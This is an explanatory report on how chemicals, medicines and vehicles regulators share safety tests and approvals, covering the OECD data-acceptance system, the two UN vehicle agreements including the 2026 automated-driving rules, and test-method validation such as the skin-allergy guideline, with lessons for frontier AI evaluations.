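# Harmonizing safety tests: what chemicals, medicines and vehicles show for frontier AI

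## What countries share when they share safety tests

Harmonizing safety tests means getting several countries to use the same tests, or tests similar enough that a company has to run them only once. Chemicals, medicines and vehicles have had such arrangements for decades. Some require a government to accept test results from abroad, and others require it to accept another government's approval of the finished product. Governments that want to test the most capable AI systems now face a similar problem, because the same product is used in many countries at once and each country can ask for its own tests.

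### One pesticide in three markets

When a company wants to sell a new pesticide in Europe, North America and Asia, regulators in each place want to know whether it poisons people, how it breaks down in soil and water, and how much of it ends up in food. In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, asked pesticide makers what the full set of tests costs. Their answers averaged about EUR 21.5 million for one new substance, according to the OECD's 2019 report *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*.

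Testing a pesticide from scratch for each of three markets would cost EUR 64.5 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because regulators accept some foreign work that doesn't quite match their own rules. Pesticide makers estimated that, without shared test methods, regulators in each additional market would reject about 35% of the data, and the company would have to repeat those tests. Repeating them for two more markets would add about EUR 15 million to the initial EUR 21.5 million, for a total of roughly EUR 36.6 million. If countries share test methods and governments must accept the results, the company pays the EUR 21.5 million once.

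The OECD estimates that sharing safety tests for pesticides saves about EUR 207 million a year, based on 11 new pesticides a year and an average of 3.5 regional markets. Including industrial chemicals, biocides (disinfectants and similar products) and some shared paperwork brings the total to about EUR 318 million a year. The programme that produces these savings costs EUR 8.4 million a year.

These figures are the OECD's own for its programme, and they rest largely on answers from companies that profit from it. The 35% is a guess about what would happen without the programme. The calculation also assumes that a company that registers a substance in one region registers it in the others too, which may overstate the saving. The costs include the secretariat and the delegates' time and travel, but not what governments spend on inspecting laboratories at home. Other choices lower the estimated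 saving. The OECD regards 35% as low, since regulators are unlikely to accept so much data from methods unlike their own. It also left out the sales that a company loses while it waits for repeat tests, which industry sources thought might cost about as much as the duplicate tests.

The EUR 318 million estimate could be much too high or much too low, but the case for sharing doesn't depend on it. If the formula used 2% instead of 35%, the saving on pesticides alone would still be about EUR 12 million a year, more than the whole programme costs. The OECD estimates that shared data and shared computer methods for predicting toxicity also reduce the number of animals used to test new industrial chemicals by about 32,700 a year.

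### Harmonization and mutual recognition

Harmonization and mutual recognition can each spare the company repeat tests, and people often confuse the two terms. Harmonization means making the rules or test methods of several jurisdictions the same, or close enough that one test satisfies them all. If Canada and Japan use the same written procedure for a skin irritation study, they have harmonized that test. Mutual recognition means that jurisdictions agree to treat each other's approvals, inspections or certificates as valid. Japan, for example, accepts a headlamp that a German authority has approved, provided both countries apply the same United Nations rules on headlamps.

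A country can have harmonized rules without recognition, or recognition without harmonized rules. But recognition tends to rely on harmonized rules, because a government that accepts a product because a foreign authority approved it wants to know what requirements the product had to meet. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system for chemicals is somewhere between the two. Governments must accept qualifying test results from each other, but each decides for itself what to do about the chemical.

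### The chain from test method to decision

The process that leads from a safety test to a government's approval or refusal has six parts: the test method, the laboratory, the data, the dossier, the classification and the decision. Countries can share any of these or keep it national. This scheme fits chemicals best, because the regulation of medicines and cars combines or skips some of the parts.

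A test method for a toxicity study specifies details such as which animal to use, what dose to give, for how long and what to measure. The OECD publishes its methods as Test Guidelines, and most countries copy them into national regulations word for word or with minor changes, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. Countries that share test methods can still require different tests, which can greatly affect a company's costs. A skin irritation study costs around EUR 2,200, while a repeated-dose toxicity study, which looks for harm from daily exposure, costs around EUR 316,000. OECD countries have agreed on the minimum information a company should supply before it markets a new chemical, but that agreement is a Recommendation, which is only politically binding, while their duty to accept each other's data is in a legally binding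 Decision.

Even the best test method produces bad data if a laboratory applies it carelessly, so countries can also share rules on how laboratories plan, run, record, check and archive studies. For chemicals, these rules are called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Each government inspects the laboratories on its own territory, and the others rely on those inspections instead of sending their own inspectors.

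Once a study's method and laboratory both meet the shared rules, other countries can accept its data, meaning they don't require the same study to be done again. A government may still disagree with the company about how to interpret the results, for example about what a few extra tumours in the high-dose rats mean, and it may ask for a further study that nobody has done yet.

The company then assembles its data into a dossier, the file of evidence it submits to a regulator. Countries can agree on a format for the dossier while keeping their own legal requirements. A first pesticide dossier costs about EUR 236,500 to prepare on average, according to the OECD survey. A second one, for another country, costs 30% of that if the company wrote the first in the OECD format and 60% if it didn't. The 30% presumably covers the work needed to meet requirements that still differ between countries.

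Governments save labour too. Reviewing a pesticide dossier and writing the report on it takes about 1.95 person-years, and a report from another country in the common format saves roughly one person-year. But the OECD estimates that about 98% of the money its pesticide work saves comes from tests that companies don't have to repeat, and the rest from common formats for dossiers and reports. A common reporting template may well be an easy place to start for frontier AI, but for pesticides it accounted for little of the savings.

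Classification turns data into a category, such as "flammable" or "toxic if swallowed", which determines what goes on the label. This step relies on the distinction between hazard, the harm a thing can do, and risk, which also depends on exposure and use. Drain cleaner has the same hazard everywhere, because it can always burn skin, but the risk is low inside a sealed factory pipe and much higher under a kitchen sink in a house with a toddler. Countries can share criteria for hazard fairly readily because the criteria describe the substance. Risk varies with how farmers spray, what people eat and what protective gear workers wear, so countries can share methods for estimating it but may get different answers.

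Each country still decides for itself whether to allow, restrict or ban a chemical. Two governments can read the same rat study and reach opposite decisions without either breaching MAD.

Vehicles are the exception, because one country can accept another's decision to approve a product. Many countries use type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle or part before sale on the basis of tests. For example, a French authority has a new seat belt tested and approves the design, and the manufacturer can then start selling it. The United States instead uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the government checks after sale. A carmaker certifies its own brakes, and the federal safety agency may later buy the car and test it. Another government can agree to honour a type approval, but a manufacturer's declaration gives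 a foreign authority less to recognize because it contains no government decision.

Countries can accept each other's verdicts on seat belts but not on pesticides, partly because of what the shared documents contain. The UN Regulations for vehicles set technical requirements, which act as a pass mark, and include the test methods for showing that they are met, according to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019). An OECD Test Guideline describes how to measure toxicity but sets no limit on how much is acceptable. A country that signs up to a UN Regulation on brakes has already agreed on what counts as good enough, so it has little left to decide about a particular car.

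Governments keep their freedom earlier, when they choose which Regulations to apply. When Uzbekistan joined the main vehicle agreement in October 2025, it declared it would not apply 11 of them, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. One of the 11 is Regulation No. 0, under which countries recognize approvals of whole vehicles, not just their parts.

### Who does the harmonizing

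Most of what follows is about five international efforts. The OECD's chemicals programme and the UN vehicle forum create binding obligations for governments. The other three, which cover medicines, chemical labels and medical devices, rely on each country to implement the common text.

The OECD's Environment, Health and Safety Programme covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, and some of its test methods are also used for medicines. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* lists all 38 OECD members and seven other countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand) as part of the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. All of them are legally bound to accept data under MAD, but most of the programme's guidance documents are not legally binding.

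For medicines, the body is the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry together write guidelines on developing, testing and monitoring medicines. It had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). In November it admitted Hong Kong as its 20th regulatory member, the Hong Kong government announced in *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026). The European Medicines Agency writes in *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* that regulators that join adopt the guidelines, and that the ICH expects them to put the guidelines into practice. This expectation is weaker than a treaty duty, and national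 law determines a guideline's legal force.

Countries harmonize vehicle rules through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, called WP.29 because it began as a working party of UNECE. Any member of the United Nations may take part. Its main agreement had 62 parties in March 2026, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) lists Regulations numbered up to 183. A party must accept the approvals of every other party that applies the same Regulation, but it has no such duty under a Regulation it hasn't chosen. WP.29 also runs a second agreement for new vehicles, under which countries agree on global technical regulations and then take them through their own national rulemaking.

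The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a United Nations scheme of hazard categories, standard phrases and warning symbols, such as the skull and crossbones on a bottle of poison. A UN committee of government experts maintains it, and UNECE provides the secretariat. The GHS becomes binding only when a country writes it into its own law, and each country may leave out hazard categories it doesn't want.

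Regulators of medical devices, which range from hip implants to diagnostic software, write common guidance through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its members include the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Each member can choose whether to follow the guidance.

### Where frontier AI comes in

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers might see how far it can help a novice with the steps of making a biological weapon, or give it access to a simulated company network and watch whether it breaks in. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, and government institutes in a few countries run some too. People look for guidance to the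 older regimes for chemicals, medicines and vehicles because the problem seems similar. A developer can offer the same model in dozens of countries on the same day. Good tests are expensive and need specialists who are in short supply, and some involve knowledge that governments would rather not spread. A government that can't do the testing itself has to rely on somebody else's result, so it needs grounds for trusting the method and the people who ran it. Chemical regulators worked out how to provide those grounds, but they had the advantage that a sample of a pesticide is the same substance in two laboratories and doesn't change over six months.

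## Choosing what to recognize: the two vehicle agreements

Governments that want to share safety tests have to decide early whether to accept each other's approvals or only write common technical rules. Vehicle regulators recognize each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement and share only technical rules under a 1998 agreement. WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, adopted matching rules for self-driving cars under both agreements in June 2026.

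### How an approval travels under the 1958 Agreement

The United Nations (2016) published Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement, the version now in use. An authority can approve a headlamp under the Agreement, for example, only if a UN Regulation on headlamps exists. A new Regulation needs a four-fifths majority of the parties present and voting, with at least half of all parties taking part. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every party, and the Regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, 13 objections are enough to stop it. The European Union casts the votes of its 27 member states, so it can block a Regulation alone at either stage.

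An adopted Regulation enters into force for every party except those that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it. A party that isn't applying the Regulation can start later on 60 days' notice, and one that is applying it can stop on a year's notice. A country that applies a UN Regulation on headlamps, for example, can keep its own headlamp standard as long as it accepts a UN approval as an alternative. The EU has instead replaced more than 50 of its own directives with UN Regulations, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026).

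The manufacturer picks one country that applies the Regulation and sends drawings and a description of the lamp to the approval authority there. A technical service, a testing organization designated by the authority, runs the tests in its own laboratory or supervises them at the manufacturer's. The service must be free from the influence of interested parties and have its competence reviewed at least every three years. Some Regulations allow an accredited manufacturer to act as the technical service. If the lamp comes in several variants, the authority picks the one likely to do worst in the tests.

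If the lamp passes, the authority gives it an approval number that begins with its country's code, such as E4 for the Netherlands or E11 for the United Kingdom. Every other country that applies the Regulation must then let the lamp onto its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking".

The tests cover a few samples, but drivers buy lamps made months or years later. So the authority must also check conformity of production, meaning that the manufacturer has procedures to keep its products identical to the approved type. It first checks these procedures before granting approval, then reviews them at least once every three years, and inspectors may pick lamps at random for testing. For the first check, the authority may accept a certificate that the manufacturer meets ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, so it doesn't always have to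 visit the factory.

The Agreement also has a safeguard clause. Suppose Japan finds that lamps with a Dutch approval fail the Regulation's technical requirements. Japan notifies the Dutch authority, which must get the fault corrected and inform all the other parties immediately. Any party may ban the lamps from its territory in the meantime. If the manufacturer hasn't fixed them within three months, the Dutch authority has to withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. It can extend the deadline by up to three months if no party that applies the Regulation objects.

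This clause covers only products that don't meet the Regulation, so it doesn't apply to a lamp that meets the Regulation but dazzles oncoming drivers. A country that wants such lamps off its market has to either persuade the others to amend the Regulation or give a year's notice and stop applying it.

The opposite problem arises when a product is too new for the Regulation. An authority can then provisionally approve the product for its own territory, if the authority can show that it is at least as safe as the Regulation requires. Other countries don't have to accept that approval until four-fifths of the voting parties that apply the Regulation have authorized it, and even then those that object can refuse to accept it.

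### Approving a whole car

Most UN approvals cover a single part or system, and a car needs dozens of them. International Whole Vehicle Type Approval, set up under UN Regulation No. 0, combines them into one approval for the complete vehicle. The authority doesn't repeat the factory assessments done for the earlier approvals, but it does assess what they left out, especially how the manufacturer assembles the car.

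Countries disagree about how strict the requirements for a whole car should be, so the Agreement allows Regulation No. 0 to contain several levels of stringency. A country that applies the regulation must accept approvals at the highest level but doesn't have to accept lower ones. Countries with milder requirements can therefore take part without obliging others to accept their standard.

Regulators are still trying to get manufacturers to use the scheme. GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 80 people from authorities, technical services and industry met in Flensburg, Germany, in June 2026 to discuss it. One outcome was a plan for materials explaining how to apply.

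### Sharing rules without sharing approvals

The 1958 Agreement fits countries with type approval, but the United States relies on self-certification, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees. If the United States applied a UN Regulation on headlamps, it would have to treat any lamp with a foreign approval as meeting American law. It would get little in return, because it issues no approvals for other countries to accept.

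Self-certification doesn't legally bar a country from joining the Agreement, which mentions it as an alternative to type approval. Australia is a party although it issues no type approvals, as its delegate pointed out in January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026). But the exchange presumably looks worse to a country with a large car industry and a full set of its own standards.

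The 1998 Agreement lets such countries take part in writing the rules. The United States, Canada and China belong to it but not to the 1958 Agreement, while the EU and Japan belong to both. Its parties establish global technical regulations (GTRs), which set requirements and ways to check compliance but don't require countries to recognize each other's approvals. The parties adopt GTRs by consensus, so one vote against can block a GTR. Under the 1958 Agreement, a large majority can adopt a rule over objections, and the countries that objected don't have to apply it.

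Under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should start its national process for bringing all or part of the GTR into its own rules after a successful vote. If it concludes at the end of that process that it can't, it has to give WP.29 the reason in writing. It doesn't have to adopt the GTR, and it doesn't have to accept a vehicle just because another country has found that the vehicle complies.

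Countries that belong to both agreements have to keep two sets of texts consistent. GTR No. 9 and UN Regulation No. 127, for example, both cover the protection of pedestrians hit by cars. As of June 2026, the GTR's third amendment included requirements for protection systems that deploy in a crash, such as pop-up bonnets, but the UN Regulation did not. The European Commission supported amending the Regulation to add them. It also supported replacing a reference to a GTR in the vehicle noise rules with a reference to the equivalent UN Regulation, in case the two texts later diverged.

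### Rules for cars that drive themselves

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 held two votes on automated driving systems. In the first, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part and voted unanimously for the new rules, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. In the second, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to the 1998 Agreement. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and GTR No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement.

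They cover systems that do all the driving under certain conditions, for example on motorways. At Level 3 of the usual industry scale, a person must be ready to take over when prompted, while a Level 4 system has to operate without that help. Other rules cover lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

A regulation on brakes can specify a speed, a road surface and a stopping distance, but no list of track tests can cover everything a driverless car will meet in city traffic. The EU's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles therefore require manufacturers to supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The new UN texts take a similar approach. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the texts rely less on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria than on how the manufacturer manages safety, its safety case,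 and monitoring after sale.

A safety case consists of claims that the system is safe, arguments for those claims and evidence to support them. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car gives way to pedestrians at night, and support this with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. The manufacturer's system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

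Regulators review the safety case and audit the manufacturer's safety management system, including the procedures it used to develop the driving system. As part of the audit, they also check whether the manufacturer's analysis of traffic scenarios missed any it could reasonably have foreseen. Because much of the evidence comes from simulation, the manufacturer also has to show that its test results are credible.

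After sale, the manufacturer must monitor how the system performs and report significant safety events to the authorities, and the cars must record safety data. Crashes are rare, so regulators also want to find warning signs that appear earlier. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes research on this that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The research used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements could tell crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 and estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. However, the records come from a study of human drivers, and software may crash in other ways.

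The UN Regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of it on 30 July, which started the six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The GTR had no such waiting period, but it has no effect in a country until that country acts on it. WP.29 also adopted 92 amendments to adapt older rules written for human drivers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

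### One set of rules in Europe, China and the United States

Covington's lawyers expect the EU to bring the UN Regulation into its type-approval system soon, with Japan and South Korea likely to follow. A manufacturer could then get its driving system approved in Germany and sell the car in Japan without repeating the assessment. The rules about where and how people may use the system might still differ between the two countries. The international carmakers' association, OICA, told WP.29 in March that countries needed to further harmonize the use of automated driving.

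China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July, the same day as the UN notice. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate had told other regulators in January that the standard would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. For example, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must bring itself to a state of minimum risk, and it must be able to change lanes to get there. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) that the industry ministry also announced stronger requirements on training and informing users. Xinhua credits China with leading the drafting of the GTR's core contents. China evidently wanted both a global text and a stricter national one.

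The United States also voted for the GTR, but it had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026. On 31 July NHTSA invited comments on updating its voluntary guidance. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety management and safety cases. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it, so the agency may still be collecting comments a year after the vote. It could start work on a binding rule in the meantime, and the 1998 Agreement leaves that choice to the United States.

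A company that wants to sell the same driverless car model in Europe, China and the United States would need a UN approval for Europe and would have to meet the Chinese standard separately. In the United States, it would certify the car against federal standards that don't yet cover the driving system.

### What each choice costs

Sharing only technical rules leads to delay and to national additions like these. A government can vote for a GTR, go through its national process and adopt nothing. Manufacturers still benefit if countries ask for similar evidence, because they can reuse much of it even when they must submit it several times. Without the 1998 Agreement, the United States and China might not have helped write the automated driving rules. OICA praised those rules for bridging the two agreements and their different ways of certifying vehicles.

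Recognizing approvals saves manufacturers more, and it gives a country without its own crash laboratory access to tested cars. But each country then depends on every authority whose approvals it accepts. A manufacturer can apply to any of these authorities, and their approvals count equally, so it has a reason to choose the quickest or most lenient, a practice called approval shopping. An authority may also have reasons to be accommodating, for example if it earns fees from applications or the carmaker employs many people in its country.

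The 1958 Agreement makes approval shopping harder. A manufacturer may submit only one application for each type, in only one country, which should stop it from taking a rejected headlamp to another country's authority. Authorities must tell each other on request which products they have refused. An authority that needs to make a significant interpretation of a Regulation must consult the others and give them 14 days to reply. These rules don't stop a manufacturer from going to the most lenient authority first, and they don't help much against products designed to behave differently during a test, like the diesel cars with defeat devices.

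Approval shopping matters more when the authority has to use its judgement. If a Regulation requires a car to stop within 40 metres, a lenient authority can't do much for a car that needs 45. The authority has far more room with a safety case, because it has to decide whether an argument about city driving is convincing. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive approved cars. The United Kingdom's delegate answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have to admit driverless cars even if nobody in its government can assess the safety case.

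The text leaves gaps for authorities to fill. In September the United Kingdom listed requirements in the new Regulation that have no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Two careful authorities could handle those gaps differently. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles has set up a workshop, first held on 15 October, where regulators and industry can compare interpretations. It's too early to know whether that will be enough, since no authority can grant an approval until the Regulation takes effect. For other fields, the lesson is probably to start recognizing approvals where a test has a clear pass mark, and to be slower where the approval depends on an assessor's opinion.

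Newer end-to-end driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive, will be especially hard to assess. Inspectors can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and they may be unable to reproduce its behaviour or find out why the vehicle crashed. Japan raised the issue in October and proposed that regulators first identify the problems and then discuss whether these systems need requirements of their own.

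Updates are another difficulty. Under the 1958 Agreement, a manufacturer must report any change to the details of an approved type, and the authority decides whether it needs new tests. That is manageable for a headlamp, but a company may retrain a driving model many times. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how the company handles its data, development, testing and changes, so authorities wouldn't have to approve each new version of the model. Other countries would then rely on a foreign authority's audit for software versions that no authority had tested.

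## Validating a test method before countries adopt it

Once the OECD adopts a Test Guideline, governments in the MAD system must legally accept results from it, so they want evidence beforehand that the method works. Validation means showing that a test method is reproducible and relevant to the hazard it should detect. For skin allergy, agreeing on a replacement for the mouse test took more than a decade from the first trials of non-animal tests, partly because experts had to work out how often the mouse test was wrong.

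### From proposal to Test Guideline

A new method often comes from a single laboratory or company. Anyone who wants the OECD to adopt it should first contact a national coordinator, who represents a country's regulators in the programme. Under the OECD's *Standard Project Submission Form*, a proposal should include a work plan, milestones and the resources needed. The coordinators from all the countries then decide together whether to accept the project. They usually meet once a year, in April, according to the OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme*, so a proposal that isn't ready in time may have to wait a year.

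The coordinators nominate experts to work on the project. Sponsors (governments, validation centres or companies) organize the laboratory studies, and independent scientists review the results. Some methods arrive with much of this work already done. The OECD then circulates a draft guideline for comment, often more than once. The OECD's *Second commenting round on the draft Updated Test Guideline 497* (2025), for example, ran from 25 November 2025 to 16 January 2026. Industry, environmental groups and animal-protection groups can contribute, but the coordinators approve the text by consensus.

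The OECD usually publishes updates within a few months of the coordinators' meeting. In 2025 the coordinators met in early April and the OECD announced 56 updates on 25 June, according to *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025), a report for the International Council on Animal Protection in OECD Programmes (ICAPO).

A country can use the same form to propose revising or deleting a guideline. The OECD recommends reassessing established methods from time to time, or when new findings raise doubts about them.

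### Getting the same result in several laboratories

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34, requires a method to be reliable and relevant. A reliable method gives consistent results when one laboratory repeats it (within-laboratory reproducibility) and when different laboratories follow the same protocol (between-laboratory reproducibility). A method may work less well outside the laboratory that developed it, for example because the protocol leaves out an important detail.

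Before paying for a large study, the sponsors run a smaller one, called prevalidation. At least one outside laboratory tries the method, and the developers fix unclear instructions or abandon the method. If they keep the method, it goes into a ring trial, in which several laboratories run it on the same samples. Three or four laboratories are often enough. The organizers decide in advance how closely the results must agree, and a statistician compares them afterwards.

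The laboratories normally receive the chemicals labelled only with codes, so that nobody can adjust a reading to fit the expected answer. This means staff may be handling a poison without knowing it. One solution in the guidance is to give them health information in sealed envelopes, which they may open only in an emergency. They return all the envelopes at the end and explain in writing why they opened any.

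Ring trials can catch bad methods. Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, describes an American study of a cell test for chemicals that act like oestrogen. The study began in about 2004 and cost more than $4 million before the organizers ended it because a seemingly minor difference in procedure kept the laboratories from reproducing each other's results.

### Getting the right result

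Laboratories can agree with each other and all be wrong. To check for this, they measure the method's predictive capacity, which is how often it gives the correct result for reference chemicals whose effects are already known.

Suppose a new test classifies 51 of 60 hazardous reference chemicals as hazardous and 32 of 40 harmless ones as harmless. Its sensitivity, the share of hazardous chemicals it classifies correctly, is 51/60, or 85%. Its specificity, the share of harmless chemicals it classifies correctly, is 32/40, or 80%.

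A regulator also wants to know how likely a positive result is to be true, which depends on how common hazardous chemicals are among those tested. In the reference set, 51 of the 59 positive results are true, or 86%. But if only 10% of the chemicals companies test are hazardous, then out of 1,000 chemicals, the test catches 85 of the 100 hazardous ones and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 85 of the 265 positive results are then true, or about 32%.

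Negative results are much more trustworthy in this example, since 720 of 735 (98%) are correct. The test would help decide which chemicals need a closer look, but a regulator who banned every chemical that tested positive would be wrong roughly two times in three.

### Replacing the mouse test for skin allergy

A skin sensitizer is a substance that can make a person allergic to it, so that later contact causes a rash. In the standard animal test, the local lymph node assay, technicians put the chemical on the ears of mice and measure how much the immune cells in nearby lymph nodes multiply. The chemical counts as a sensitizer if the cells multiply at least three times as much as in untreated mice.

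Each non-animal test covers an earlier step in how the allergy develops. Guideline 442C measures whether the chemical binds to protein fragments. Guideline 442D uses skin cells, which in one version are engineered to produce a light-emitting enzyme when the chemical activates them. Guideline 442E tests for markers on immune cells that show the cells have responded.

The light-emitting cell test, KeratinoSens, went through its ring trial in less than a year, from mid-2009 to early 2010. The OECD adopted it and the protein test in 2015, and the immune cell test in 2016. But no single one of these tests could replace the mouse test, and there was no Test Guideline for combining them.

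The coordinators held a special session on this in December 2017 and set up an expert group in early 2018, according to the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026). The United States, the European Commission and Health Canada led the project. The coordinators endorsed the result in April 2021, and the OECD adopted Guideline 497 that year, about 12 years after the KeratinoSens ring trial began.

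Guideline 497 contains defined approaches, which are set combinations of tests with a fixed rule for interpreting the results. The simplest uses one test from each of the three earlier guidelines and adopts the result that at least two of them share. Results close to a test's cut-off don't count. In the KeratinoSens test, for example, the cut-off for a positive result is a 1.5-fold increase in the enzyme, and anything from 1.35 to 1.67 is borderline. If no two tests clearly agree, the outcome is inconclusive and the company needs more evidence.

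The expert group compared these methods with mouse data on 168 chemicals (135 sensitizers and 33 non-sensitizers) and with human data on 66 chemicals (55 sensitizers and 11 non-sensitizers). Some methods lacked results for a few of the chemicals.

| Method | Sensitivity against mouse data | Specificity against mouse data | Sensitivity against human data | Specificity against human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
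| Protein test (442C) | 70% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| Skin cell test (442D) | 71% | 70% | 71% | 82% |
| Immune cell test (442E) | 81% | 67% | 87% | 55% |
| Two out of three, all results | 74% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Two out of three, conclusive results only | 82% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Mouse test | – | – | 94% | 22% |

When all results are counted, the combination did barely better than the protein test alone. It did better on the chemicals where it reached a conclusion, but it was inconclusive for 34 of the 168 (20%). So its main advantage is probably that it separates clear cases from doubtful ones.

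The combination can miss chemicals that become sensitizers only after air or the body transforms them, because cells in a dish may not reproduce that change. Of 29 such chemicals, it identified 19, missed 4 and reached no conclusion on 6.

### Mice or people as the reference

A test meant to protect people should ideally be checked against human data, but these are hard to get. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to many substances, and accident records seldom give an exact dose. Data on harmless chemicals are especially scarce because people have less reason to study them. Guidance Document 34 therefore treats animal data as the default when human data are insufficient.

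The experts collected 2,277 results of skin allergy patch tests on volunteers, dating back to the late 1950s. Of the 2,255 that were reliable enough, about 73% didn't show whether the chemical was a sensitizer, mainly because the researchers had usually tested only one dose.

How accurate the new tests looked depended heavily on which reference data they were compared with. Britain and Denmark found that, judged against the mouse data, the cell and protein tests missed more sensitizers among fat-soluble chemicals. Denmark suggested that these chemicals didn't dissolve well enough to reach the cells, but many of them poisoned the cells, so they must have reached them. Other experts then checked the human data and found that most of the mouse test's false alarms were also for fat-soluble chemicals. In at least some of these cases, the new tests may have been right and the mouse test wrong.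 But the human data covered only 12 fat-soluble chemicals, so the question remains open.

Computer predictions lost less sensitivity on the same chemicals. The OECD attributes this to the programs' training on animal results. Their agreement with the mouse data is therefore weaker evidence that they are accurate, because a program trained on mouse results can learn the mouse test's mistakes.

The mouse test's low specificity against human data, 22%, appears to rest on two correct answers out of nine, so one more would have raised it to 33%. The evidence supports the OECD's claim that the combination is at least as good as the mouse test, but not a precise estimate of how much better it is. Still, toxicologists had dozens of chemicals with known effects in people, and developers of dangerous capability tests for AI have nothing comparable.

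The coordinators haven't settled how much weight to give agreement with animal tests in future. They gave mixed answers when asked before a December 2022 workshop, according to the OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023).

### One test or a fixed combination

A single test is cheaper to run and easier to validate than a combination of tests, but a combination can cover several steps in a biological process. When results within a combination conflict, someone has to decide how to interpret them. If each country's experts did this separately, they could draw different conclusions from the same data. Guideline 497 avoids this by setting the rule in advance. The expert group initially considered only combinations that used fairly simple rules and laboratory tests the OECD had already validated.

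A combination of methods is also usable only if every component is available. The OECD doesn't write guidelines that require a unique patented instrument or process, because every laboratory should be able to follow the guidelines and no company should get a monopoly. One of the original combinations in Guideline 497 included predictions from a commercial program, Derek Nexus. The expert group asked for a second version that used the OECD's own software instead.

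Once a test has been validated, developers of a similar test can run theirs on a shorter list of reference chemicals and show that it performs as well. In 2025 the OECD extended Guideline 497 so that laboratories could substitute similar tests in the existing combinations of tests without changing the rule for interpreting the results.

### Is validation too slow?

Many people in the field think validation takes too long and is underfunded. Harrill puts the average cost of a validation study at $300,000 to $500,000. Sponsors struggle to raise this money, and to keep it when schedules slip, key staff leave, and customs rules make it hard to send chemicals abroad. The coordinators have called on OECD countries to urgently provide resources for showing that methods developed in single laboratories are reliable.

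Interested parties may pay when governments don't. ICAPO (2024) reports that two animal-protection groups answered an OECD call for funding to update its guidance on eye hazards. Companies also pay to validate tests they hope to sell. Such funding gets useful work done, but it makes independent management and review more important.

Critics can also point to a double standard. Many older animal tests became OECD guidelines through long use, without formal validation by today's criteria. A new method has to pass a ring trial and then match the results of an animal test that might not pass one itself. Until countries accept the new method, laboratories keep using the old one, even if it is worse.

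Some people have therefore suggested making ring trials optional. Defenders reply that regulators in dozens of countries won't accept results from a method that only its inventors have used successfully, and that companies could go to court to challenge decisions based on it. If trust in shared methods broke down, governments might go back to asking for their own tests, including animal tests. Ring trials have also revealed problems that would have been hard to find otherwise, such as differences between plastic dishes that the same company sold in different regions.

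The defenders seem to be right about ring trials. The KeratinoSens trial took less than a year, while adoption took another five, so skipping the trial would have saved little time. The failed oestrogen study suggests that more checking before a ring trial would save more. But this doesn't justify every other delay or resolve the complaint about funding.

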